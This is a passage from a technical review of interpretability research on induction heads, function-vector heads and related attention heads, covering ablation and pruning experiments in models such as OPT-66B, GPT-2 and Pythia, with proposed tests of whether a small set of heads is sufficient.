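The comparison somewhat favors FV heads because they are ranked by their effect on answers in few-shot prompts, and the experiment then measures accuracy on few-shot prompts. Yin and Steinhardt used different tasks for the two steps, but the prompts had the same form. Induction heads, in contrast, are ranked on random text. This difference could exaggerate the gap between the two kinds of heads, but it doesn't explain why removing induction heads reduced accuracy no more than removing random heads.

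Exclusion also can't show why the shared heads matter, because a head in the top 2% on both scores stays in the model in both experiments. These heads could be important because of their FV role, their induction role, or the combination of the two.

Finally, the result is an average over tasks. Yin and Steinhardt classify 32 of the 45 tasks they used for scoring and testing as abstractive, and induction heads should be least useful on these tasks.

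### Why earlier ablations gave a different answer

Yin and Steinhardt think earlier work credited induction heads with more importance mainly because some studies measured the token-loss difference instead of few-shot accuracy. Their other two reasons are that some studies did not control for the overlap with FV heads and some used only small models.

The first and third reasons can't explain the results of Crosbie and Shutova, who measured accuracy in models with 8 and 20 billion parameters. The overlap with FV heads might explain part of their results, but the kind of task probably matters too, since their largest effects came where the model can find the answer in the prompt. The damage from their attention knockout is also harder to attribute to a separate FV role, although FV heads also attend to the example answers, which the knockout would have hidden from them. Repeating the "Foo"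 and "Bar" experiments with the top FV heads spared would help considerably in determining how much the overlap explains.

Yin and Steinhardt also cite the OPT-66B study by Bansal and colleagues as showing that removing induction heads harms few-shot accuracy. Bansal and colleagues didn't run that experiment, but the concern about overlap still applies to their results, because the FV score can just as easily produce a correlation between prefix matching and importance.

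### The opposite result for token-loss difference

Yin and Steinhardt repeated the ablation with exclusion on 10,000 ordinary texts, measuring the token-loss difference. In models above 345 million parameters, removing induction heads now had a larger effect than removing FV heads, though the gap narrowed as models got bigger. In the smallest models, removing either kind had little more effect than removing random heads.

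The likely explanation is that ordinary text contains a lot of repetition and few sets of solved examples. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, by Kerem Şahin and colleagues, provides good evidence for this. In 31.7% of positions in their training data, the current token and the one before it had already appeared together in the same text. An induction head can predict many of these tokens. When the researchers calculated the token-loss difference only where such copying could not help, it no longer jumped suddenly early in training.

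The two measures can even move in opposite directions during training. In three 3-billion-parameter models studied in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, few-shot performance improved while the token-loss difference declined, because the models' predictions improved faster for early tokens than for later ones.

### Induction heads that become FV heads

Yin and Steinhardt examined eight training checkpoints from each of the seven Pythia models to see how the two kinds of head develop. Strong induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000. Their scores rose sharply and then leveled off or fell slightly. FV heads appeared at around step 16,000, and their scores increased gradually until the end of training. Few-shot accuracy began to improve at about the time induction heads appeared and kept improving long afterward.

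Many heads that became strong function-vector (FV) heads had high induction scores early in training, comparable to those of heads that remained induction heads. Their induction scores then fell as their FV scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt found no head that changed from an FV head to an induction head.

This one-way pattern is less informative because induction appears about 15,000 steps before the FV mechanism, so a head has little chance to be an FV head first. It is more interesting that the two roles often occurred in the same heads, even though hundreds of other heads in the model could have become FV heads.

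Yin and Steinhardt propose two explanations, which they present as conjectures.

The first hypothesis is that induction heads are an early version of FV heads. On this view, copying from context is easy to learn and gives the model a starting point for a more abstract mechanism that eventually replaces it. This fits the falling induction scores and the small effect of removing the remaining induction heads. The main evidence against it is that some FV heads had low induction scores throughout training, so induction can't be a necessary stage for every FV head.

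The second explanation is that FV heads combine induction with some other mechanism. A head's induction score would then fall because it divides its attention among several functions while still doing induction. This would explain the correlation between the scores. If the combination were essential, FV heads that do little induction should matter less, but removing them did substantial damage.

That objection to the second conjecture is weaker than it looks, because the "non-induction" FV heads in the experiment were only outside the top 2% on induction. The typical FV head is around the 90th to 95th percentile on induction, so many of these heads may do a moderate amount of it. The heads in GPT-J that had high FV scores but didn't match prefixes on random text are better evidence against the conjecture.

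### Training a model with less copying

Yin and Steinhardt suggested testing the first conjecture by removing induction heads during training. Şahin and colleagues did something similar. They trained two 1-billion-parameter models on the same text, but for one they ignored the loss on every token that completed a two-token sequence already seen earlier in the passage. If a passage mentioned "Mrs Dursley" twice, for example, the second "Dursley" would not count toward the loss. This greatly reduced the training signal for copying.

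The method worked fairly well. After 5,000 training steps, the ordinary model continued a repeated random sequence correctly 93.7% of the time, compared with 13.3% for the model trained with less copying. A third model, for which the researchers ignored the same number of tokens at random, scored 93.5%. The drop was therefore due to which tokens they ignored, not the smaller amount of training signal.

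The table shows the effect on heads and on 34 abstractive tasks with five examples in each prompt.

| Measure | Ordinary training | Less copying |
|---|---|---|
| Heads whose prefix-matching score ever exceeded 0.8 (of 128) | 12 | 1 |
| Accuracy on abstractive tasks | 20.6% | 19.5% |
| Accuracy when none of the examples has the correct answer | 15.1% | 22.1% |

FV heads still developed in the model trained with less copying and mattered for abstractive tasks. Şahin and colleagues also found that the two models began to learn these tasks at about the same time. This is strong evidence against the version of the first conjecture in which a model needs many strong induction heads before it can form FV heads.

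The result leaves open a weaker version of the claim that FV heads develop from induction heads. Prefix matching did not disappear completely, and FV heads might need only a small amount of it. Or FV heads might develop from induction heads when these are available and in some other way when they are not. Both models also had low accuracy, and more capable models could develop differently. A comparison at 2.8 billion parameters showed similar trends.

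### A repeat in dense, grown and looped models

In October 2026, Ferdinand Kapl and colleagues repeated the ablation with exclusion in three models of about 3 billion parameters, as part of *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*. All three were trained on the same 100 billion tokens in the same order:

- The dense model had 36 separate layers from the start, which is the usual design.
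- The grown model began with four layers. At intervals the researchers copied four layers from the middle of the stack and inserted the copies, until the model had 36. The copies then trained separately.
- The looped model had 28 layers and ran a block of eight of them twice, so that each token still passed through 36 layers.

Kapl and colleagues scored FV heads on 29 tasks and tested the models on 19 others. They measured how many words each answer shared with the correct one. They calculated the token-loss difference using short ranges of positions around the 50th and 500th tokens.

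Yin and Steinhardt's main findings held in all three models. Removing FV heads reduced few-shot performance more than removing induction heads did, but reduced the token-loss difference less. These models share keys and values between heads, so the pattern isn't limited to the older type of attention in Pythia and GPT-2.

But the grown model, like the looped one, depended more on its induction heads than the dense model did. With 9% of heads removed, the effect of losing FV heads stopped growing after the early tokens, while the effect of losing induction heads kept growing. In the grown and looped models, induction heads eventually mattered more than FV heads for predicting later tokens, but in the dense model FV heads mattered more throughout the 4,096-token text.

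This last result also complicates the view that FV heads serve few-shot tasks and induction heads serve ordinary text. Removing FV heads from the dense model raised the loss more than removing induction heads did, at every stage of an ordinary text. The token-loss difference mostly did not show this because the increase was similar at early and late positions and canceled out in the subtraction.

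The grown model gives some further evidence on the first conjecture, because each copied head has a known ancestor. Ten of the 12 strongest induction heads descended from two heads in the original four-layer model that already did induction. Six of the 12 strongest FV heads descended from two other heads in a different layer. In this model, the strongest early induction heads were not the main source of FV heads, although the ancestors of the FV heads may have done some induction too.

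Each model came from a single training run, so some of the differences could be due to chance. The result still suggests that the importance of induction heads depends on both how a model was built and its size.

### What this means for OPT-66B

Heads with high prefix-matching scores in OPT-66B may have survived pruning because they also act as function-vector (FV) heads. Bansal and colleagues could not have checked this in their 2022 study, because Todd and colleagues did not introduce the FV score until 2023. Nobody appears to have measured FV scores in OPT-66B since then.

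In smaller models, induction scores and function-vector (FV) scores are correlated strongly enough that the correlation could explain why induction heads survive pruning. Suppose the typical induction head in OPT-66B also ranks around the 90th to 95th percentile on FV score, and that the importance ranking matches the FV ranking exactly. Pruning the 70% of heads ranked least important would then leave most induction heads in place, even if induction contributed nothing to the tasks.

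Ranking heads by importance and by FV score is unlikely to give exactly the same order, but the two measures are probably related. Both measure how a head affects the model's probability for the correct answer on task prompts. Most of the important heads in OPT-66B were also in its middle layers, where Todd and colleagues found the highest FV scores in most of their models. This is only weak evidence of a relationship, because other useful heads could be concentrated there too.

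The FV explanation is probably incomplete. FV heads found with the usual method respond to examples in the prompt, but OPT-66B's head-importance rankings were fairly similar with and without them.

It is also uncertain how well the exclusion result extends to a larger model. The largest model that Yin and Steinhardt tested has 7 billion parameters, about a ninth as many as OPT-66B. In their ablations, FV heads mattered more in larger models, but the FV scores themselves showed no clear trend with size and were unusually low in Llama 2 7B. The reason for the trend in the ablations is therefore unclear, so it is risky to extrapolate to OPT-66B, where it would make induction heads without an FV role nearly irrelevant to few-shot accuracy.

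Measuring FV scores in OPT-66B would be feasible, since Todd and colleagues did it for Llama 2 70B, which has more heads. With 25 shuffled prompts for each of 18 tasks, as they used for GPT-J, it would take about two million runs on short prompts. A researcher could then compare how often different groups of heads survive 70% pruning:

| Group of heads | Survival if induction matters | Survival if the FV role matters |
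|---|---|---|
| High prefix matching, average FV score | Well above 30% | About 30% |
| High FV score, average prefix matching | About 30% | Well above 30% |
| High on both | Well above 30% | Well above 30% |

Excluding only the top 2% of heads by FV score, as in the ablation experiments, would not be enough here. A head at the 90th percentile would pass that filter but would probably still survive pruning because of its FV role. The first group would need to contain heads with FV scores near the middle of the range, and OPT-66B may have few strong induction heads like that because the two scores are correlated.

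## Heads that copy concepts, rules and passages

So far, any head that scores low on both prefix matching and the FV score has counted as "other". But the prefix-matching score is measured on random tokens, which contain no words, sentences or rules. A head that copies whole words, or meaning instead of spelling, could score close to zero on that test and still behave much like an induction head. If such heads are common, more of the heads that survive pruning may be induction-like than the earlier counts suggest.

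Random text is a narrow test. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) reports that the classic induction pattern accounts for less than 2% of attention on prose, and that a token following a two-token match gets more than twice as much attention as one following a single-token match. So heads mostly do something other than classic induction on ordinary text, though shares of attention don't show how much a head matters.

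### Scoring heads that copy whole words

Language models often split a word into several tokens; "waxwing", for example, can become "w", "ax" and "wing". Feucht, Todd and colleagues proposed in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) that models copy text by two routes. Token induction heads copy one token at a time, while concept induction heads copy a whole word or name. They looked for both kinds of head in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters: Llama-2-7b, Llama-3-8b, OLMo-2-7b and Pythia-6.9b.

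They scored each head by its effect on the model's predictions. The concept copying score works as follows:

1. Write a block of random tokens, then "waxwing", then a line break and the same block again. The repetition gives the model a reason to expect "waxwing" next.
2. Replace everything before the line break with different random tokens, so that nothing in the prompt points to "waxwing".
3. Take the head's output at the last token of the second block in the original prompt, and insert it at the same position in the altered prompt.
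4. Supply "w" as the next token and measure how much the insertion raises the probability of "ax".

The token copying score uses random tokens in place of the word and measures the effect on the very next token. If $\tilde{p}$ is the altered prompt and $a_h$ is the head's output at the chosen position, the two scores are

$$\text{concept}(h) = \mathbb{E}_{c}\big[P(c_2 \mid \tilde{p},\, a_h := a_h^{\text{original}}) - P(c_2 \mid \tilde{p})\big]$$

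$$\text{token}(h) = \mathbb{E}_{r}\big[P(r_1 \mid \tilde{p},\, a_h := a_h^{\text{original}}) - P(r_1 \mid \tilde{p})\big]$$

where $c_2$ is the second token of a word or name and $r_1$ is the first of the random tokens.

The concept score depends on skipping a token. At the position where the researchers insert the output, an ordinary induction head would pass on only "w". If the insertion also makes "ax" more likely, the head has probably passed on information about the whole word. The head might instead copy any two consecutive tokens, so Feucht and colleagues also measured the effect on the second of two random tokens. In every model, the largest such effect was at most a third of the largest effect for real names.

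Few heads ranked near the top on both scores, which were negatively correlated in three of the models and uncorrelated in Llama-3-8b. The two kinds of head also attend to different tokens. When Llama-2-7b is about to copy "windowpane", which it splits into "window", "p" and "ane", its token heads attend to "window" and its concept heads attend to "ane".

Prefix matching identifies the token heads fairly well. In Llama-2-7b, the correlation between prefix-matching score and token copying score is 0.63. It misses most of the concept heads, although a few have prefix-matching scores as high as 0.20.

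The concept effects are tiny, which is one reason for caution. The top concept head in Llama-2-7b raised the probability of the second token by only 0.0011, and the next head had about a tenth of that effect. Rankings based on such small differences probably contain noise, which would reduce the overlap between the two lists even if the same heads did both jobs. The removal experiments are better evidence that the two kinds of head differ.

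### Removing one route at a time

Feucht and colleagues gave the models a numbered list of ten words, followed by a second list to complete with translations, synonyms, antonyms or exact copies, depending on the task. They then mean-ablated the heads that ranked highest on each score. The table shows the results for Llama-2-7b.

| Task | Example | Concept heads removed | Token heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|
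| Translating into English | "flocon" to "flake" | Large drop | Little change |
| Giving the antonym | "messy" to "neat" | Large drop | Little change |
| Copying English words | "coin" to "coin" | Little change | Little change |
| Copying random tokens | No meaning to use | Little change | Large drop |

Each removal destroys a different task and leaves the other intact, so general damage to the model can't explain either drop in performance. The usual control, removing random heads, can't rule out general damage as firmly.

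A model without its token heads can also lose the exact wording of a text but keep its meaning. After Feucht and colleagues removed the top 32 token heads from Llama-2-7b, about 3% of all its heads, the model paraphrased a sentence that it would otherwise have copied exactly. Llama-3-8b, with the same number removed, rewrote a short Python loop as an equivalent one-line expression.

The row on copying English words is probably the most important for pruning. The model can copy them with either kind of copying head, so removing one set has little effect. The gradient importance score can also understate these heads' importance, because it is computed for each head with all the others in place. The tasks Bansal and colleagues used to rank heads in OPT-66B were in ordinary English, so both kinds of copying head may have looked less important than they are.

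The separation was less clean in other models. In OLMo-2-7b, removing concept heads also reduced accuracy on random tokens. In Pythia-6.9b, removing token heads also impaired performance on translation, synonyms and antonyms. Feucht and colleagues say they have no good explanation for the Pythia result, but suggest that the two routes may be partly fused because the model was trained on only 0.3 trillion tokens, compared with at least 2 trillion for the others. OPT-66B was also trained on far less text than the Llama models, so it may resemble Pythia more than Llama in this respect.

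### Meaning and task in translation

Concept heads could be the same heads as FV heads. The concept and FV scores had a weak positive correlation in all four models, and in each Llama model one head ranked first on both scores by a large margin. Removing either type of head damaged translation.

A second experiment shows that the two sets nevertheless have different functions. Feucht and colleagues took the outputs of Llama-2-7b's top concept heads while the model translated "child" from Spanish into Italian. When they inserted these outputs while the model was translating a different word from Japanese into Chinese, it produced the Chinese word for "child", so the concept heads had changed the meaning but not the language.

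FV heads had the opposite effect. When the researchers moved their outputs from a French-to-English prompt into a German-to-Russian one, the model translated the original German word into English. However, moving FV outputs from the Spanish-to-Italian prompt failed to make the model answer in Italian. The successful case still suggests that FV heads carry the task and concept heads carry the content. Translation needs both, so an ablation that measures only accuracy can't distinguish the two types of head.

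This limits what follows from Yin and Steinhardt's finding that removing induction heads, with the top FV heads spared, did no more harm than removing random heads. They used random tokens to identify induction heads, so most concept heads would have stayed in the model. Their result concerns token copying, and copying meaning could still matter for few-shot tasks.

### Heads that track relations between words

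Ren, Guo and colleagues (2024) had earlier tried to widen the idea of induction in *Identifying Semantic Induction Heads to Understand In-Context Learning*. Their "semantic induction heads" attend to one word and raise the probability of a related word. For example, a head that attends to "pen" might make "writing" more likely, because a pen is used for writing.

They searched the 384 heads of InternLM2-1.8B using scientific abstracts with labeled relations. They considered a head only at positions where it gave the first word in a relation at least 2.2 times as much attention as any other token. They converted the head's output into token probabilities and calculated how much of the increase went to the related word, much as the copying score does for the attended word.

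The best heads scored close to 0.3 for the link between a verb and its subject or object. When the researchers replaced the related word with an arbitrary one, every head scored below 0.1. For each of seven other relations, such as "part of" and "used for", between 5 and 15 heads stood out.

The main evidence that these heads help with in-context learning is that they formed at about the same point in training as the model's ability to discover a pattern from examples, after roughly 4 billion tokens. As with Olsson and colleagues' results for large models, something else that developed at the same time could explain that ability.

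The term "semantic induction head" also uses "induction" more broadly than usual. An ordinary induction head promotes the token it attends to, but a semantic induction head promotes a different one, so a test for copying could easily miss it.

### Induction over rules

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied heads that seem to work with rules. Their main task uses groups of three tokens in the pattern ABA or ABB. With ordinary words instead of their random tokens, an ABA prompt could be "cat dog cat, sun map sun, pen cup", where the next word should be "pen". They propose that models solve it in three stages:

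1. In early layers, symbol abstraction heads register whether the third item in each example matches the first or the second.
2. In middle layers, symbolic induction heads use this to predict whether an A or a B comes next.
3. In later layers, retrieval heads fetch the actual token, here "pen".

To find the symbolic induction heads, they compared pairs of prompts that have the same answer but follow different rules. The partner of the prompt above would be "dog cat cat, map sun sun, cup pen". This follows ABB, and its answer is also "pen". They inserted a head's output at the end of the second prompt into the same place in the first. If the head carries the word "pen", nothing should change. If it carries the rule, the model should switch to ABB and answer "cup". The head's score is the resulting shift in logits from "pen" toward "cup":

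$$s = \big(\ell_{\text{cup}} - \ell_{\text{pen}}\big)_{\text{after}} - \big(\ell_{\text{cup}} - \ell_{\text{pen}}\big)_{\text{before}}$$

The first version of the paper, from February 2025, covers only Llama3-70B and reports that the symbolic induction score had a correlation of 0.82 with the FV score and 0.13 with prefix matching. The extended version from June covers 13 models from the GPT-2, Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 families, with 124 million to 72 billion parameters. It gives revised correlations of 0.86 and 0.11 for Llama-3.1 70B.

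Yang, Campbell and colleagues conclude that symbolic induction heads and FV heads are essentially the same, and that ordinary induction heads are a separate set. The first conclusion is well supported for this task. But they calculated the FV and symbolic induction scores on the same ABA and ABB prompts, and both scores measure the effect of replacing a head's output in one prompt with its output from another. FV scores from a broad mix of tasks might agree less with the symbolic induction scores. On word analogies, the heads' scores had low or negative correlations with their scores on other tasks.

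The second conclusion is too strong, because a correlation of 0.11 doesn't mean the sets are disjoint. If 100 of the model's 5,120 heads scored 1 on each measure and the rest scored 0, a correlation of 0.11 would mean about 13 shared heads, compared with 2 expected by chance. That is similar to the partial overlap Yin and Steinhardt found in smaller models.

The usual FV score is also calculated only at the end of the prompt. When Yang, Campbell and colleagues calculated it at the third item of each example, its correlation with the symbolic induction score fell to 0.06, and its correlation with the symbol abstraction score rose from 0.06 to 0.47. Heads that prepare information earlier in the prompt can therefore matter for the task and still have a low FV score.

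A model can also follow these rules without symbolic induction heads. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained transformers with GPT-2 Small's settings from scratch on the ABA and ABB task. The models formed symbol abstraction heads but applied the rule by gradually rotating the representation at the last position until the right token was where the model reads its output. These models learned only one narrow task, but they show that two models can have the same ability without using the same kinds of heads.

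### Inserting a rule into Gemma 2-2B

Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, used an intervention to test the match between symbolic induction heads and FV heads, which until then had been only a correlation. Wessel made one function vector for each rule by averaging head outputs over prompts with ten examples, then added it to the residual stream in prompts with no examples. These prompts contained only two tokens, so they did not indicate which rule to follow. Wessel then repeated the test, zeroing either the seven symbolic induction heads or the nine retrieval heads at the last position.

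| Condition | Correct under ABA | Correct under ABB |
|---|---|---|
| No vector | 1% | 11% |
| Function vector added | 86% | 88.5% |
| Vector added, symbolic induction heads removed | 65% | 89% |
| Vector added, retrieval heads removed | 13% | 28.5% |
| Random vector of the same size added | 0% | 0.5% |

The vector replaces the symbolic induction heads completely for ABB and partly for ABA. It can't replace the retrieval heads, because the model still has to fetch the right token from the prompt. An FV head can therefore depend on later heads, much as an induction head depends on an earlier previous-token head.

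The accuracies make the experiment look more natural than it was. Wessel multiplied the vector by 25, and at its original strength it raised ABA accuracy to only 2%. The vector also combined the outputs of 29 heads, not just the seven symbolic induction heads. The experiment didn't test the effect of removing nine other heads, which would have been a useful comparison.

Wessel also found that mostly the same heads handled the task whether the prompt had one example or ten, although the effect of individual heads grew up to eightfold. This could partly explain why importance rankings in OPT-66B were moderately similar across prompts with different numbers of examples. The growth also means that a ranking based on prompts with few examples could place a rule-carrying head much too low.

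### Two definitions of a retrieval head

In work on long prompts, "retrieval head" instead means a head that finds a relevant passage. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of identifying such heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The older method counts how often a head attends most to the token that the model is copying from a sentence hidden in a long text. The paper's new method measures how much attention goes from the words of a question to the passage that answers it.

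The two definitions shared only 8 of their top 32 heads, though that is more than the one expected by chance. They shared 32 of their top 64. Removing the top 32 heads by the newer definition made the model fail almost completely at finding a hidden sentence, while removing the top 32 by the older definition did much less damage.

The older definition was based on this same hidden-sentence test, yet it was worse at finding the heads the test depends on. A researcher who counted the "retrieval heads" that survive pruning could therefore reach quite different conclusions depending on the definition and the length of the list.

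### One family or several

All these kinds of head use attention to find information in the prompt that helps predict what comes next, but they differ in what they find and how they use it.

| Kind of head | Where it attends | What it promotes or carries | Prefix matching on random tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token induction | The token after an earlier copy | That token | High |
| Concept induction | The end of the next word or name | The word's meaning | Mostly low |
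| Semantic induction | A word with a known relation | The related word | Not established |
| Symbolic induction | The last item of each example | The rule | Mostly low |

Some evidence suggests that concept heads and token-copying heads have a common origin. In OLMo-2-7b, some of the top concept heads had high token copying scores earlier in training, similar to the FV heads that began as induction heads in Pythia. Feucht and colleagues found this pattern less clear in Pythia-6.9b. Each of the four models also had a few heads that ranked in the top 64 for both token and concept copying.

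It seems better to treat induction-like heads as several kinds when studying which heads survive pruning. Removing token heads and removing concept heads have opposite effects in Llama-2-7b, and a single "induction-like" label would hide this. The label could also easily stretch to cover almost any head that uses context.

### What a fair overlap test would score

A fair test in OPT-66B would score every head in the intact model for token copying, concept copying, rule-following and the FV role, then check which heads survive pruning. The scoring would take a lot of compute but is feasible. With 1,024 prompts, the number Feucht and colleagues used, each copying score would take about 4.7 million runs on short prompts. The test should also score heads at positions before the end of the prompt, since the usual FV score misses heads that act at those earlier positions.

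The researcher would need to fix the definitions and cutoffs before checking which heads survive pruning. If each kind consists of the top 2% of heads on its score, every new kind adds at most 92 heads. Fifteen kinds with no overlap would contain 1,380 heads, almost exactly the number that survive 70% pruning, so anyone who kept adding definitions could make the composition claim look true. Survival rates are harder to inflate this way, because each kind's rate can be compared with the 30% expected by chance and with the rate for similarly active heads in the same layers.

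The importance ranking should include tasks that require each kind of copying, such as translation, repeating random tokens and completing ABA patterns. In ordinary English tasks, one kind of copying can substitute for another, so both can look expendable. Removing token and concept heads together would also reveal any importance that separate removals hide.

Finally, the researcher should count the surviving heads that have unremarkable scores on every test. If several hundred of the 1,382 did, "induction-like" would be a poor description of the survivors as a whole, even if every kind of copying head survived at well above the chance rate.

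## Whether a small set of heads is sufficient and unique

An irreducible core of heads has to be sufficient on its own, and any sound search method should find the same heads. Counting the kinds of heads that survive pruning does not test either condition. The surviving heads in OPT-66B might therefore not form a core, even if every one of them scored highly on some test of copying or task information.

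### Necessity, sufficiency and uniqueness

Let $H$ be all the heads in a model, and let $A(K)$ be its few-shot accuracy when it keeps only the heads in a set $K$, with all its feed-forward blocks in place. Let $\varepsilon$ be the loss of accuracy that a researcher will tolerate, such as two percentage points. For a set of heads $S$:

- $S$ is necessary if removing it does clear harm: $A(H \setminus S) < A(H) - \varepsilon$.
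- $S$ is sufficient if the model works with only those heads: $A(S) \ge A(H) - \varepsilon$.
- $S$ is irreducible if it is sufficient but no smaller set inside it is.
- $S$ is unique if it is the model's only irreducible sufficient set.

A small set of heads can be sufficient without being unique. For example, in a hypothetical model with three heads, heads 1 and 2 do the same job, and head 3 does a different one that the task also requires.

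| Heads kept | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | 80% |
| 1 and 3 | 80% |
| 2 and 3 | 80% |
| 1 and 2 | 50% |
| 3 only | 50% |

Removing head 1 or head 2 alone does no harm, so only head 3 looks necessary in tests that remove one head at a time. But head 3 isn't sufficient by itself. The model has two irreducible sufficient sets, heads 1 and 3 and heads 2 and 3, so it has no unique core, and two researchers could correctly identify different sets.

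Most experiments on induction and function-vector (FV) heads test whether the heads are necessary. Crosbie and Shutova, like Yin and Steinhardt, removed heads and measured the damage. The pruning experiment by Bansal and colleagues tests whether the remaining heads are sufficient, but that set is much larger than any plausible list of induction and FV heads.

### The missing experiment

The direct test of the sufficiency claim is to keep only the induction and FV heads. None of these three studies reports it. In OPT-66B it could work like this:

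1. Score every head for induction and for the FV role in the intact model, and take the top 2% on each score. This gives at most 184 of the 4,608 heads.
2. Keep those heads and all the feed-forward blocks. Replace the output of every other head with its average, and repeat the test with zeros.
3. Measure few-shot accuracy on tasks that played no part in the scoring.
4. Do the same with 184 random heads from the same layers, and with the 184 heads that have the highest importance scores.
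5. Add back the heads that induction depends on, such as previous-token heads and the context-matching heads that Saanum and colleagues found, and see whether accuracy recovers.

The comparison in step 4 is essential because keeping only 4% of the heads would give the remaining components inputs unlike anything in training, so accuracy could collapse even if the right heads were kept. If the 184 most important heads also failed, the experiment would show only that 184 heads are too few, or at least that neither way of choosing them works. If they succeeded and the induction and FV heads failed, the sufficiency claim would be false for that cutoff.

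Scoring the heads would take most of the computation. The test itself needs only a few evaluations of the model, so a 7-billion-parameter model would be a sensible first choice.

### Five induction heads and their community

Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, compared removing a few induction heads with removing a larger group of heads connected to them. To find the connections, Wang measured how well the directions that one head writes to in the residual stream match the directions that a later head reads from:

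$$C = \frac{\lVert RW \rVert_F}{\lVert R \rVert_F\,\lVert W \rVert_F}$$

Here $W$ is the matrix for what the earlier head writes, $R$ is a matrix for what the later head reads, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The result runs from 0 to 1 and depends only on the model's weights, so computing it doesn't require running the model on any text. Wang linked pairs of heads with unusually high values and divided the heads into communities with a clustering algorithm. In GPT-2, the five strongest induction heads all fell into one community of 30 heads. The same head had the strongest link into the keys of all five, and it was a known previous-token head, so the method recovered the standard induction circuit.

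Wang then mean-ablated different groups of heads and measured the gain from repetition, which is the average loss on a block of 128 random tokens minus the average loss on an exact copy of it. The table shows how much of this gain each ablation eliminated. The last column is for random heads from outside the community, equal in number to the whole community.

| Model | Community | Five induction heads | Community without its induction heads | Whole community | Random heads outside it |
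|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 30 of 144 | 60.8% | 72.9% | 94.7% | 2.4% |
| GPT-2-medium | 47 of 384 | 4.7% | 75.4% | 93.4% | 2.0% |
| GPT-2-large | 184 of 720 | 3.6% | 102.0% | 108.5% | 23.9% |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 32 of 144 | 63.7% | 100.5% | 101.3% | 63.5% |
| Pythia-160m | 25 of 144 | 60.0% | 92.1% | 86.2% | 6.9% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 443 of 1,024 | 41.3% | 96.9% | 97.1% | 2.9% |

Removing the five strongest induction heads never eliminated copying, even though repeating random tokens is the task that defines them. The GPT-Neo result is weak evidence because random removals did about as much damage there, and Wang treats it as a caveat. In GPT-2-medium and GPT-2-large, removing the five heads made almost no difference. Other heads may have compensated, or models of that size may have more than five strong induction heads.

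The community results show that a wide group of heads is necessary for copying, but they don't show that every head in the group contributes. In GPT-2-large, removing the community also raised the loss on ordinary text by 4.8 nats, which is severe general damage. In Pythia-2.8B, removing a control group that contained only 222 of the 443 community heads still eliminated 90.5% of the gain, so the community includes many more heads than must be removed to break induction.

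The last column for Pythia-2.8B is the closest of these results to a test of sufficiency. Removing a random 443 of the 581 heads outside the community reduced the gain by only 2.9%, so the remaining 57% of the model's heads were enough to copy random tokens. This supports the idea that many heads are irrelevant to induction, but it doesn't show that a small core is sufficient, and few-shot tasks probably need more than copying.

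### Self-repair

Removing a head changes the input to later heads, and their outputs may change in response. If this change makes up for part of the loss, it is called self-repair. A head that contributed little starts contributing more, or a head that was suppressing the answer suppresses it less. This differs from simple redundancy, in which two heads always write the same thing.

A circuit in GPT-2 contains heads of both kinds. GPT-2 usually completes prompts such as "After Mary and John arrived, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Researchers traced this ability to 26 heads, including name movers that copy the right name to the output, backup name movers that take over when the name movers fail, and negative name movers that make the right name less likely. *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models* (Faumi and Sumanathilaka, 2026) measured how much each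 group directly added to the right name's logit relative to the wrong one's. The name movers added 3.6, the backups added 0.4, and the negative name movers subtracted 2.1.

The table shows how repair could work in such a circuit, with invented numbers for each head's contribution to the correct answer's logit.

| Head | Intact model | Main head removed |
|---|---|---|
| Main | +2.0 | 0 |
| Backup | +0.2 | +1.1 |
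| Opposing | −0.8 | −0.1 |
| Total | +1.4 | +1.0 |

The main head contributes 2.0, but removing it lowers the total by only 0.4. A researcher who removed heads one at a time and measured the damage would conclude that the main head hardly matters. Removing only the backup would have an even smaller effect, because the main head would still be there.

Wang's results for GPT-2 follow the same pattern. Removing the previous-token head alone reduced the gain from repetition by 1.9%, and removing the other 24 non-induction heads in the community reduced it by 13.5%. Removing all 25 together reduced it by 72.9%, nearly five times the sum of the separate effects. The previous-token head is essential to the textbook mechanism, but it would have seemed almost irrelevant if it had only been tested alone. Wang measured only the model's loss, so it is unclear whether the other heads changed their behavior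 when that head was removed or had already been doing the same thing.

Self-repair makes outdated importance scores a bigger problem. A backup head does little in the intact model, so pruning from a fixed list will remove it early. A method that removed the main head first and then recalculated the scores could keep the backup. The two pruned models might work equally well with different heads remaining.

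### How much the heads need the feed-forward blocks

Any sufficient set of heads in OPT-66B would still depend on the feed-forward blocks. Bansal and colleagues found that the model could lose about 20% of these blocks when the prompt contained no examples, but only about 10%, or six blocks, when it contained one or five. Learning from examples therefore seems to need more of the feed-forward blocks than answering without examples.

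Removing several blocks together can also do more harm than removing each one alone would suggest. With zero or one example in the prompt, removing any single block from the first 30 layers left accuracy the same or better on the vast majority of tasks. But the model could lose only about 13 of its 64 blocks at once, even without examples. With five examples, most tasks depended on some of the early blocks too.

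Bansal and colleagues also pruned heads and feed-forward blocks together. With no examples in the prompt, removing 70% of the heads and 20% of the blocks lowered average accuracy by five percentage points. They call this drop small, but many of the tasks have only two possible answers, so five points can be a substantial part of the margin over guessing. The pruned model still had about 42 billion of its 66 billion parameters, most of them in the feed-forward blocks.

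A circuit can fail even when all its heads are kept, if the feed-forward blocks are damaged. Faumi and Sumanathilaka removed 30% of the feed-forward neurons in GPT-2 and left all 26 heads of the name circuit in place. Accuracy at choosing the right name fell from 94.8% to 17.7%, far below the 50% expected from guessing. One of the main name-mover heads now gave 65% of its attention to the wrong name and 5% to the right one. It still copied a name, but damaged information from elsewhere in the model had directed its attention to the wrong one.

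They attribute the result to pruning having removed the largest neurons, which they say held the information about names and positions. But their stated method removes the neurons with the smallest input weights, so the cause is uncertain. The result still shows that a model can keep all the relevant heads after pruning and give systematically wrong answers.

### Small circuits for single tasks

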